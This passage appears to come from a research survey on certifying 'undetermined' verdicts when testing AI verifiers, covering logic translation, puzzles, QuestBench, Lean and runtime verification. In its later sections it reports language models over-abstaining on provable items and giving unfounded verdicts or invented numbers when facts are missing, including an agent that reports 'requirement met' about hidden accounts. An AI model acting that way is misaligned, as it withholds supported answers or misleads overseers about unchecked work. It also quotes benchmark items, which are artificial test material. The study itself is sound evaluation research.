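Contradictory formalisations caused 41 of the 52. The language models introduced the contradictions during translation, so they aren't errors in the datasets' own formulas. As with the two conflicting logs, the prover could derive any conclusion from a contradiction.

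Canoğlu and Qara give the example of a model that translates an exclusive "either ... or" as an inclusive one. It may seem odd that this causes a contradiction, since the inclusive reading is usually the weaker of the two. When the phrase is a premise by itself, the misreading does weaken it, and weakening consistent facts can't make them inconsistent. The danger is greater when the phrase is the condition of a rule:

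- Sawyer is a poet.
- Sawyer is a musician.
- Sawyer is not famous.
- If Sawyer is either a poet or a musician, then he is famous.

If the "or" is exclusive, the rule doesn't apply because Sawyer is both, and the four sentences are consistent. If it is inclusive, the rule applies and implies that he is famous, which contradicts the third sentence.

The same misreading causes no contradiction in the undetermined item about Sawyer, but it changes the verdict from "undetermined" to "true". Given only that he is a poet, the inclusive version of the rule proves that he is famous.

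The program misses these contradictions because it stops at the first proof and never finds that the opposite can be proved too. Pei and colleagues check that the premises are consistent before they run either query. If the translated claims contradict each other, their program reports an error instead of a verdict. If the contradiction appears only after the language model adds its own definitions, their program removes the conflicting definitions and continues.

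A consistency check can't find every bad translation. The original formulas for Bonnie's story have a fault other than inconsistency, and the inclusive reading of the rule about Sawyer the poet is consistent but still leads to the wrong verdict. To find errors like these, a person or program has to compare the formulas with the English.

### Checking the translation itself

Having experts reread every formula to fix the errors is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested whether a language model could help reviewers decide which formulas to check first. The model is given a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the names, and labels the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. If the label is incorrect or uncertain, it also proposes a replacement. Reviewers check the uncertain formulas first, then those labelled incorrect, then those labelled correct.

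In the original data, 57.5% of the entries had correct formulas. A reviewer who worked in random order would have to check 76% of the entries to raise this share to 90%. With Gemma's judgements and replacements, checking about 20% was enough. Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. It approved about half of the entries, and more than 97% of those were correct.

These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer never makes a mistake, but the two real reviewers disagreed about 9.1% of the formulas. The method also leaves some errors among the approved entries unless someone reads those too. If models share a habit, such as reading "either ... or" inclusively, the model that checks a formula may approve a mistake made by the model that wrote it.

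Language models may translate better than their FOLIO scores suggest. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2026), by several of the same researchers, concludes that conversational models translate single sentences well. In that paper, OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 80% on sentences from FOLIO's training split. Brunello and colleagues calculate that a perfect translator would score only about 82% against references as faulty as those in the validation split. The 80% may therefore reflect errors in the references as much as the model's limits.

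Even good translation of single sentences may not be enough for whole items. If a model got each sentence right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would translate six premises and a conclusion without a mistake only 70% of the time.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid relying on a language model's judgement. Their program checks a formula against the English in four steps:

1. It confirms that the formula is well formed.
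2. It parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, and lists the possible readings.
3. It converts each reading into a formula by fixed rules.
4. It has Z3 test whether any of these formulas is equivalent to the one under examination.

If one reading is equivalent to the translation, the program certifies the translation. It rejects the translation only if it has examined every reading and found no match. If the search was incomplete, or the rules don't cover a construction in the sentence, it gives no verdict. The same principle distinguishes a timeout from a proof that no answer follows.

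When Clark and Katz used the program to screen translations before passing them to a solver, every answer the system gave was correct. The program can also help repair rejected translations. Feedback raised the share that a language model fixed from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest permitted reading raised it to 62.6%.

These results come mostly from ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, which all use templates, along with a new set of deliberately difficult cases. Clark and Katz didn't test FOLIO, whose longer sentences may produce more abstentions. Their formulas also have no equals sign, which is needed to write "at least two" or "only one", so the program can't handle a requirement that nobody own two administrator accounts.

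A certified sentence can also be ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book, and the program accepts either formula. Suppose Ann and Ben are students, and the property is "Ann and Ben read the same book". The property is undetermined on the first reading and true on the second. If the certified translation uses the first reading, a verifier that reasonably adopted the second would be marked wrong.

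A tester could filter out such items by running the solver's two queries on every combination of the listed readings and keeping only the items whose verdict never changes. Six sentences with two readings each have 64 combinations, which is little work for a solver on items of this size.

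## Constraint puzzles, proof assistants and partial execution traces

Some puzzles are small enough for a reader to list every world by hand, without a solver. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line with A somewhere before B, and the property is "C is last". Three people can line up in six ways, and three of those put A before B:

- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

C is last only in the first line. That line and either of the others form a witness pair, so the verdict is "undetermined".

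### When most of the worlds agree

Unlike a single witness pair, the full list also shows how evenly the worlds divide. C is last in one and not last in two. If a tester secretly picks one of the three lines at random and marks the verifier against it, a verifier that always answers "false" will be right two times out of three, although nothing it has seen supports that answer. With ten people in a line and no facts about their order, "false" is right nine times out of ten for "J is last".

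A guess can therefore look like knowledge when the claim has the same truth value in most of the possible worlds. Marking the answer against the certified verdict instead of the hidden arrangement fixes this. Counting the worlds also lets a tester vary the split, to see whether a verifier that answers "undetermined" when the claim holds in one world in two still does so when it holds in one in a hundred.

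### Law-school logic games

AR-LSAT is a collection of logic games from American law-school admission tests held between 1991 and 2016. The puzzle about six technicians comes from it. Another game, which Raza and Milic-Frayling use as an example in their prompts, concerns what Vladimir and Wendy eat one Tuesday:

- Each eats breakfast, lunch, dinner and a snack, and neither eats the same food twice.
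- They never eat the same food at the same meal.
- Breakfast is hot cakes, poached eggs or an omelet.
- Lunch and dinner are each fish, hot cakes, macaroni or an omelet.
- The snack is fish or an omelet.
- Wendy eats an omelet for lunch.

Wendy can't have a second omelet, so her snack is fish, and Vladimir's snack must then be an omelet. Seven complete menus still satisfy the conditions, and Vladimir eats fish in six of them. In the seventh he has poached eggs, macaroni, hot cakes and an omelet, while Wendy has hot cakes, an omelet, macaroni and fish. "Vladimir eats fish" is therefore undetermined, though a candidate who tried three or four menus could easily conclude that he must eat fish.

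The exam asks which of five options must, could or cannot be true. Raza and Milic-Frayling use three functions to turn this wording into queries for the solver Z3. is_sat checks that some world satisfies both the conditions and the option, is_unsat checks that none does, and is_valid checks that the option is satisfiable and its negation is not.

| Wording | Conditions with the option | Conditions with its negation | Example |
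|---|---|---|---|
| could be true | satisfiable | not checked | Vladimir eats poached eggs. |
| must be true | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Vladimir eats an omelet. |
| cannot be true | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | Vladimir's snack is fish. |
| could be true but need not be | satisfiable | satisfiable | Vladimir eats fish. |

The last row defines "undetermined", and an exam's answer key doesn't show which options meet that definition. The right answer to a "could be true" question may be undetermined, or it may be something that must be true. The wrong options in a "must be true" question may be either undetermined or impossible. Running both queries on every option could turn the 230 questions in AR-LSAT's test set into as many as 1,150 items with certified verdicts.

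The printed listing of is_sat appears to omit the line that adds the option. As printed, the function would check only the conditions and accept every option in a "could be true" question. This is probably a printing error, since the method answered 71.3% of the questions correctly with GPT-4. But the same error in working code would fill a dataset with false "undetermined" labels, because both queries would return "satisfiable" for every option.

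Translation errors can have the same effect. One condition in the technicians puzzle is that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. Raza and Milic-Frayling give an example of a faulty formula that requires only some type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair. Both could then repair televisions, so options that the puzzle rules out come back as possible. In one of the method's concrete test cases, both repair televisions, which exposes the error.

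The method marked about 50 of its 230 answers as verified, and three of those disagreed with the dataset. Raza and Milic-Frayling checked their corrections against the original exam's answers, which agreed, so the three errors apparently arose when the dataset was compiled.

### Puzzles with clues removed

ZebraLogic's generator deletes clues but stops before a second solution appears. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) removed more clues from 48 ZebraLogic puzzles until 24 had two solutions, 8 had three and 16 had four.

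One of their puzzles has three houses, each with an occupant's name, nationality and favourite sport. Each attribute can be arranged in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 worlds before any clues. Four clues remain:

- Eric is in the second house.
- The Dane is somewhere to the right of Arnold.
- The British person is somewhere to the right of the person who loves tennis.
- The British person is not in the third house.

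The British person can't be in the first house, because someone lives to their left. The third house is also ruled out, so the British person is in the second. Eric is therefore British, and the tennis lover is in the first house. Arnold lives to the Dane's left, so the Dane must be in the third house and Arnold in the first. That leaves Peter in the third house, so "Peter is the Dane" is true. The clues don't determine which of Eric and Peter prefers soccer and which prefers basketball. Two worlds therefore remain, and "Peter loves soccer" is undetermined.

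Hou and Tang know every solution of every puzzle, so they have a witness pair for any question on which two solutions differ. But they didn't use the puzzles as verification items. They state in the prompt that some clues are missing and that any arrangement that fits is acceptable. A tester reusing the puzzles would have to remove the statement about missing clues because it gives away the answer.

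An audit of Hou and Tang's first set of prompts found that some still displayed the removed clues. The solver had certified that the shortened list of clues allowed several solutions, but the language models were given a longer list that allowed fewer. Hou and Tang regenerated all the data, then had a program read each displayed prompt, solve it and compare the solutions with the intended ones. Anyone who makes undetermined items needs this check, because a certificate covers only the facts that the solver received.

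Their experiments also show that agreement, whether among one model's repeated answers or between models, is poor evidence that the clues allow only one solution. On the puzzles with four solutions, each of three open-weight models gave its most common solution in 65% to 78% of its valid answers. Picking evenly at random would have produced about 35%, which is above 25% because the most common solution is identified after the picks are made. Any two of the models had the same most common solution on 66% to 77% of the 48 puzzles, compared with about 39% by chance.

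The models could usually find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added one clue that singled out a particular solution, the models gave that solution 77% to 100% of the time. The solution they favoured also depended on the order in which the prompt listed each attribute's values. When that order was reversed, the models gave the solution that a search in the new order would reach first 33 to 41 percentage points more often.

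This suggests that a verifier could look for its own certificate with little computation by solving the puzzle twice, with the values listed in different orders. If the two arrangements both satisfy the clues but differ on the property, they are a witness pair, which a short program can confirm. If the verifier gets the same arrangement twice, it still can't tell whether the clues determine the property.

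Hou and Tang's second set of puzzles is less suitable for testing verifiers. It assigns five entities (E1 to E5) to five values (V1 to V5) by means of exclusions such as "E1 is not in V2", and the list excludes exactly those pairings that occur in no solution. For a question about one pairing, a verifier can therefore read off the verdict without reasoning:

- If the list excludes the pairing, the verdict is "false".
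- If the entity has only that value left, the verdict is "true".
- If the entity has several values left, including that one, the verdict is "undetermined".

Questions about combinations avoid this. In the first problem, E1 is in V1 or V3 and E2 is in V1 or V5, so neither placement can be determined. But "if E1 is in V1, then E2 is in V5" is true, because the two can't share a value.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* contains many undetermined items as a by-product. To confirm how many clues it takes to refute a wrong answer, its program checked that the wrong answer is compatible with every set of one fewer clue, a total of 37,363 sets for 18 questions. The true solution is also compatible with every set, so none of them proves or refutes the wrong answer.

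Other puzzle sets rely on judgement. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), models may answer "N/A" to linguistics puzzles that they can't solve from the examples given, and a language model judges whether a modified puzzle still has its original answer. A solver could not easily replace the language model, because the rules of a natural language are harder to write down than those of a grid puzzle. Even for grid puzzles, a solver's failure to return a solution doesn't show that the answer is undetermined. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes a system that confused "animal" with "pet" when translating a solvable puzzle into constraints. The constraints contradicted each other, so the solver returned no solution.

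### Problems that lack one value: QuestBench

A verifier that recognises an undetermined item should ideally also know what to ask next. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one piece of information. Each problem consists of variables, the values they can take, constraints that connect them, the values already known, and a target variable to solve for. A problem is underspecified if the target's value doesn't follow from the rest. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't work out how many she has now without knowing how many she started with.

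A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would fix the target, whatever those values are. Li and colleagues keep problems for which a single variable is sufficient, and call them 1-sufficient. Suppose we are told that Alice is smart and that smart, strange people are pleasant, and we must decide whether Alice is pleasant. Learning that she is strange would settle the question, but learning that she is not strange would leave it open, so whether she is strange is not a sufficient variable. It becomes sufficient if we are also told that smart, pleasant people are strange, because learning that she is not strange would then show that she is not pleasant.

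The check on 40 accounts with 20 hidden is not 1-sufficient, because reading one hidden account may not settle it. Finding one without two-factor login would show that the requirement isn't met, but finding one with it would leave 19 to read. An agent may therefore have to ask about all 20.

QuestBench has four families of problems:

| Family | Problems | What is missing | What the model must find |
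|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | 1,150 | one attribute of Alice | whether she has another attribute |
| Planning-Q | 7,500 | one fact about how some blocks are stacked | the shortest way to rearrange them |
| GSM-Q | 23,642 | one number in a school maths problem | the answer |
| GSME-Q | 6,590 | the same, with the problem written as equations | the answer |

For Logic-Q, the generator searches backwards from the target through the rules. It collects every set of facts that would make the target true and every set that would make it false. The search also uses contraposition, which ProofWriter's procedure lacks. The generator then looks for two sets that are identical except that Alice has some attribute in one and lacks it in the other. It removes that attribute and, if the remaining facts don't settle the target, shows them to the model. In the example about Alice, the two sets are "smart,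 strange" and "smart, not strange", and the generator shows the model only "smart".

This construction comes close to producing a witness pair. The target is true in the worlds obtained by adding the attribute and false in those obtained by adding its negation. A dataset maker could store one world of each kind with almost no extra work.

In Planning-Q, a program lists the possible starting positions and finds the shortest plan for each. If every position has the same plan, the right response is "No questions needed", even though part of the starting position is unknown. If there are two plans, the right questions are about facts that separate the positions needing one plan from those needing the other. Making the maths problems relied more on human work. Annotators translated each problem into equations, a program checked that the equations gave the known answer, and the makers then withheld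 one necessary number.

The model chooses a question from a list. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the prompt has no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step. The last row is for a simple search program that looks up to ten steps deep.

| | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSM-Q | GSME-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 84.7 | 96.7 |
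| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 | 96.7 |
| Search program | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between tasks is more likely to still hold. The maths problems average 3.5 variables and the logic problems 38, which probably explains much of the difference.

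Models score low on Logic-Q even when they can do the underlying reasoning. When Li and colleagues restored the missing fact, the models could solve nearly all of the problems. Counting only the problems a model could solve once complete barely changed its score for choosing the right question, and Gemini's stayed at 37.4%. On Planning-Q, the same restriction raised Gemini's score from 47.3% to 53.8%, so weak planning accounts for part of the failure there.

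In a separate test that mixed complete and incomplete problems, the models were told to solve the complete ones and answer "not sure" to the incomplete ones. On Planning-Q, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but Gemini answered "not sure" to only 1.4% of all the problems, Claude to 4.6% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. The models therefore gave unfounded verdicts on nearly every incomplete planning problem.

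Results on Logic-Q look better, but a program that always answered "not sure" would outscore two of the three models. Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of "not sure" answers that are right with the share of incomplete problems that get that answer. Gemini scored 60.9 out of 100, Claude 57.1 and GPT-4o 36.3. Always answering "not sure" would score about 59 with this mix of complete and incomplete problems. Li and colleagues' baseline, which assigns "not sure" at random to the right number of problems, scores 42.

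Noticing that something is missing and identifying it were largely separate skills, with a correlation across problems and models of 0.09 on Logic-Q and 0.11 on Planning-Q.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train a model to answer "I don't know" on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Every puzzle has a known solution, so the model's refusals reflect how hard a puzzle is rather than whether facts are missing. One version declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

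### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only after checking every step, but the trustworthiness of an "undetermined" label from it depends on what it was given to check. *LeanReasoner* (Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) uses a language model to translate a question into two Lean theorems, one for the property and one for its negation. A second model then proposes proof steps, up to 64 for each unproved goal, and Lean checks them. The search ends when it finds a proof, runs out of steps to try or reaches three minutes.

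Jiang and colleagues count the system as correct on a question labeled Unknown when it proves neither theorem. Lean has certified nothing in that case, just as when any prover times out. Even running out of steps is not evidence that no proof exists, because the 64 suggestions are only a sample of what Lean allows. A system whose search never found a proof would get every Unknown question right and score 33% on the 600 ProofWriter questions they use, which are evenly divided among three labels.

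This scoring is reasonable for comparing systems on a dataset that already has labels, but not for creating labels.

Lean can certify that an item is undetermined if someone states the claim as a theorem about interpretations of the facts. Jiang and colleagues enter the facts as axioms, for example that Hudson is a cat and that all cats are animals. Lean can't prove from within those axioms that a further statement, such as "Hudson is hungry", has no proof. Someone can instead leave "cat", "animal" and "hungry" open to interpretation and prove that the facts hold in two interpretations, one where Hudson is hungry and one where he isn't. For a world with a single individual, each proof takes a few lines, and Lean checks the result as strictly as any other theorem.

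A proof assistant can also handle items that finite-model finders cannot, such as the one about whether a log has a last entry. For the endless log, Lean can check that if the entries are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, "greater than" satisfies the facts and every entry n has entry n + 1 after it.

### Logs of systems that are still running

An endless log is a realistic possibility for a server that nobody plans to switch off. A verifier that watches such a system sees only the events so far, and the requirement often concerns the whole run. Researchers call this kind of checking runtime verification. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart set out a version with three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). Given the events so far, the verdict is:

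- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the property;
- false, if every possible continuation violates it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

These are the same verdicts that a verification item can have, but with different names. The shown facts are the events so far, each complete run that begins with those events is a world, and a witness pair is two continuations, one that satisfies the property and one that violates it.

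Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, "Nobody ever logs in without a second factor" is a safety property, and "Someone eventually reviews alert 12" is a liveness property. The table tracks both examples as a log grows.

| Events so far | Nobody ever logs in without a second factor | Someone eventually reviews alert 12 |
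|---|---|---|
| 500 logins, all with a second factor | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| then one login without it | false | inconclusive |
| then a review of alert 12 | false | true |

The safety property is open after the first 500 logins, and would still be open after five million, because the next login might not use a second factor. A single login without one refutes the property permanently. Only an additional fact could establish it, such as a rule that the server rejects any login without a second factor. One review establishes the liveness property permanently, but no amount of waiting refutes it, because the review could always come later.

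A verifier's report of "requirement met" after 500 good logins is correct if the requirement covers only the events recorded so far, but unfounded if it also covers future events. A test item therefore has to specify which events the requirement covers and whether the log is complete, since a finished run has no future events to consider.

The inconclusive verdict comes with a certificate. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart write properties in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements containing "always", "eventually" or "until". Their method builds two automata (machines with a fixed number of states), one that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the property and one that accepts exactly the runs that violate it. After each event, a program checks whether each automaton can still accept some continuation of the run. If both can, the verdict is inconclusive. These checks serve the same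 purpose as the pair of solver queries, and they always finish because the automata are finite.

A person or program can inspect the continuations even when they are infinite, because an automaton that accepts any continuation accepts one made of a finite stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever. For the safety property, one witness repeats "login with a second factor" forever, and the other has one login without a second factor and then repeats the same loop.

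Some requirements, such as "every alert is eventually reviewed", stay inconclusive whatever the log shows. Any waiting alerts may still be reviewed later, and even if staff have worked promptly so far, the next alert may wait forever. A tester could generate any number of certified undetermined items from this requirement, but they would be poor ones because a verifier could answer them all from the requirement's wording without reading the log. The tester also could not build matched pairs of settled and undetermined items, because no log would settle the requirement.

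Adding a deadline fixes this. "Someone reviews every alert within 24 hours" becomes false as soon as one alert has waited longer, so a tester can pair a log in which an alert has waited 23 hours with one in which it has waited 25. The first log leaves the claim undetermined if nothing else in it breaks the rule, and the second makes the claim false.

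## Scoring verifiers, and how language models perform

In a matched pair of logs, an alert might have waited 23 hours in one and 25 in the other. A verifier that answers "undetermined" to both gets the 23-hour log right without reading it. A single accuracy figure can hide this, so testers need separate rates for unfounded verdicts and unnecessary abstentions.

Recent results differ on which error is more common. On FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA, five recent language models mostly erred by abstaining when a proof existed. On mathematical and medical questions that lack a necessary fact, other models often answered anyway.

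### A rate for each kind of error

Three possible answers to three kinds of item make nine combinations:

| Correct verdict | Verifier answers "true" | Verifier answers "false" | Verifier answers "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | correct | opposite verdict | over-abstention |
| false | opposite verdict | correct | over-abstention |
| undetermined | unfounded pass | unfounded failure | correct |

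The unfounded pass rate is the share of undetermined items that the verifier marks "true", and the unfounded failure rate is the share it marks "false". Testers should report them separately because an unfounded pass may put a faulty system into use, while an unfounded failure usually leads someone to spend time investigating a system that may be sound. The over-abstention rate is the share of settled items that the verifier marks "undetermined".

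Recall for "undetermined" is the share of undetermined items on which the verifier gives that answer, so it equals 100% minus the two unfounded rates. Precision for "undetermined" is the share of the verifier's "undetermined" answers that are correct. Recall and precision for "true" and "false" are defined the same way.

On a test of 300 items, with 100 for each of the three correct verdicts, a verifier that always answers "undetermined" has 100% recall on undetermined items, but its over-abstention rate is also 100% and only a third of its answers are correct.

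Precision depends on both the verifier and the mix of items. Suppose a verifier recognises 90% of undetermined items and wrongly abstains on 10% of settled ones. On the 300 balanced items, of which 100 are undetermined, it answers "undetermined" 110 times and is right 90 times, a precision of 82%. If only 100 items in 1,000 are undetermined, it gives that answer 180 times and is still right 90 times, so its precision falls to 50%. A precision figure from a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't apply to an audit in which undetermined checks are rarer.

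### Lucky guesses, stated confidence and penalties

Marking answers against the withheld facts rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a verifier must judge, for each of 100 companies, whether all 40 administrator accounts have two-factor login. It sees only 20 of the accounts at each company, and all 20 have it. If all the hidden accounts also have it at 90 of the companies, a verifier that always answers "true" would score 90%, even though the correct verdict is "undetermined" every time.

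The withheld facts can still be used to check stated probabilities. If a verifier estimates a 90% chance that all of a company's accounts comply, the tester can check whether about 90% of the companies given that estimate do comply. If so, the verifier is calibrated. Its estimates would help someone decide which company to inspect first, but they don't establish that any company meets the requirement. A tester who asks for "confidence" should specify whether it concerns the property or the verdict, because a verifier can assign a 90% probability to the accounts complying and a 100% probability to the shown facts leaving the question open.

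Penalties for wrong answers are another way to discourage guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the tester chooses the penalty λ. A model with probability p of being right gains p − λ(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is better than saying "I don't know" only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 83% with a penalty of 5 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

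Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Each model was told the penalty for a wrong answer and that it could abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed their behaviour. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, which is worse than if it had never answered.

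A model can also output its confidence, and a program can abstain for it whenever that confidence is below the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained for this approach with models trained directly on the penalties. The two approaches did equally well when errors were not penalized, and training on the penalties did better when they were.

All these questions have answers, so "I don't know" is never correct, whereas "undetermined" can be the correct verdict on a verification test. If "undetermined" earns 1 point on undetermined items and 0 on settled ones, the threshold changes. A verifier that has ruled out "false" should then answer "true" when its probability that the item is true is above (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which is two thirds when the penalty λ is 1.

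That scheme also rewards giving up, since a verifier that always answers "undetermined" averages a third of a point on a balanced test. A tester can prevent this by adding a fourth answer, "I could not work it out", which scores 0 on every item, and by penalizing a wrong "undetermined" like any other wrong verdict. With a penalty of 1, always answering "undetermined" then averages minus a third of a point, which is less than the 0 earned by always answering "I could not work it out".

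### Over-abstention on logic items

Canoğlu and Qara tested their method of combining language models with a theorem prover and published precision and recall for each verdict. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model received 182 items from FOLIO, 225 from ProofWriter and 210 from the hardest part of ProverQA, and wrote a step-by-step proof before giving a verdict.

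The table gives their results in percent, pooled over the five models, before the prover changed any answers.

| | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on true items | 81.3 | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| Recall on false items | 72.2 | 80.3 | 47.1 |
| Recall on undetermined items | 91.7 | 99.7 | 92.6 |
| Precision of "undetermined" | 72.2 | 72.8 | 49.4 |
| Over-abstention rate | 19.7 | 18.7 | 47.4 |
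| Unfounded verdicts, both kinds | 8.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 |

Across the three datasets, the models recognised 94.9% of undetermined items but also answered "undetermined" on 27.0% of true items and 30.8% of false ones. They gave the opposite verdict on only 0.2% of true items and 2.7% of false ones. On ProverQA, 62.5% of their answers were "undetermined", although only 33.3% of the items were, so about half of those answers were wrong.

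The published percentages imply that, of the models' 1,050 answers to undetermined items, 33 were unfounded passes (3.1%) and 21 were unfounded failures (2.0%). Of their 2,035 answers to settled items, about 587 (28.8%) were over-abstentions. These figures are calculated as if all the datasets' labels were correct, but some are not.

The models often abstained because they stopped reasoning too soon. One ProofWriter item asks whether Bob is green. It states that Bob is cold and red, and gives these rules among others:

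- Cold people are smart.
- Smart people are furry.
- Furry, red people are big.
- Big people are kind.
- Kind, big people are not green.

The statement is false, and the proof uses each rule once. Grok 4.3 worked out that Bob is smart, then stopped and answered that nothing determined whether he was green. This is the same mistake as labelling a timeout "undetermined".

The models wrongly abstained more often when the proof was longer. On ProofWriter, they abstained on 2.0% of settled items that needed one step, 16.7% of those that needed two, and about 25% of those that needed three to five. Most of the increase came from two models. At the proof length where each abstained most, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 20 of 30 settled items and Grok 4.3 on 12 of 30. The other three models never abstained on more than 6 at any length.

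On ProverQA, the prover confirmed every step in 71% of the proofs that ended in over-abstention, close to the 75% for correct "true" and "false" answers. But the abandoned proofs were much shorter, averaging 4.9 steps compared with 8.7 for the correct answers. On FOLIO, 26% of the models' over-abstentions came with no proof steps.

High recall on undetermined items is weak evidence of skill, even when the system uses a prover. Canoğlu and Qara tested a system in which a language model translates the whole item into logic and a prover looks for a proof of the property or its negation. If the prover finds neither, the system answers "undetermined", even when a bad translation is the reason. On FOLIO this system recognised 96.3% of undetermined items, more than the models did on their own, but only 71.4% of true items and 61.9% of false ones.

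Giving the prover a second try at the models' "undetermined" answers corrected many of them. Recall rose from 72.8% to 88.8% on true items and from 66.5% to 82.3% on false ones, but fell from 94.9% to 93.0% on undetermined items. The prover's checks also helped in judging how much to trust the models' own verdicts. On ProofWriter, those verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when the prover had confirmed every step of the proof, and 65.5% when it had confirmed only some.

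These results may not hold for other prompts or models. An ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt might produce a different mix of errors, although its overall accuracy on ProverQA was also 65.0%. Most of the five models are small or inexpensive versions, and Grok 4.3 ran at low reasoning effort. Stronger systems may over-abstain less, as GPT-5.4-High did on the False items in *QMFOL*, though those are different problems.

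*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that Google's PaLM 540B was biased towards answering Unknown on ProofWriter when given worked examples to imitate. A worked example of a true or false item contains a proof, but no natural chain of reasoning leads to "unknown", so the examples of unknown items only stated that no combination of the facts and rules proved or disproved the statement. Such an example doesn't show a model how far to search before answering Unknown.

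In the same experiments, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues found that including undetermined items largely removed a shortcut. Without those items, most statements containing "not" were false and most others were true, so a model could score well by looking for that word.

### Unfounded answers when a question lacks a fact

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reported the opposite problem. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

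The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Average recall hardly changed with model size across versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Precision was generally high, so when the models abstained, they were usually right to.

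This evidence is less exact than a test on certified items, because no solver confirmed that the questions were unanswerable. A small language model decided whether each response counted as an abstention, and it was right on 88% of the responses that people checked. Its error rate is too low to explain recall near zero, but it could affect comparisons between models with similar scores. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

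Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned that information was missing and how often it abstained in its final answer. They used four subsets of AbstentionBench and missing-premise mathematics problems that Chenrui Fan and colleagues had compiled.

| | Reasoning mentions the gap | Final answer abstains |
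|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |

Both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. In the accounts example, an agent making this mistake would write that 20 accounts are hidden, assume they resemble the other 20, and report "requirement met". A test that scores only final answers cannot distinguish this agent from one that never noticed the hidden accounts.

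*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

People do better on such questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether questions were "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". Some were school mathematics problems with one number removed, and others were common-sense questions. The 83 people whose answers they analysed recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, though they were more accurate on answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both.

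Seven reasoning models abstained less reliably than the volunteers, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. The comparison is approximate because the volunteers chose between two buttons, while the models wrote free text that another model judged.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

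This may be because the logic datasets offer "uncertain" as a standard answer, while a mathematics problem usually doesn't. Prompts also affect how often models abstain. When Gu and colleagues told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, abstention rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised recall, without much loss of precision, with a prompt that described when to abstain.

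But offering models the option to abstain isn't always enough. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave models a similar warning, and the models were still less reliable at abstaining than at answering. In QuestBench, models almost never answered "not sure" on incomplete planning problems, although the instructions told them to.

The wording of the question may also matter. "How many eggs does Janet have now?" implies that there is a number to find, whereas "Bob is green: true, false or uncertain?" does not. Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that models tended to replace missing numbers with estimates, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and then calculate from them. A model can complete a sum with an invented number, but inventing a rule about Bob would violate an instruction to use only the facts given.

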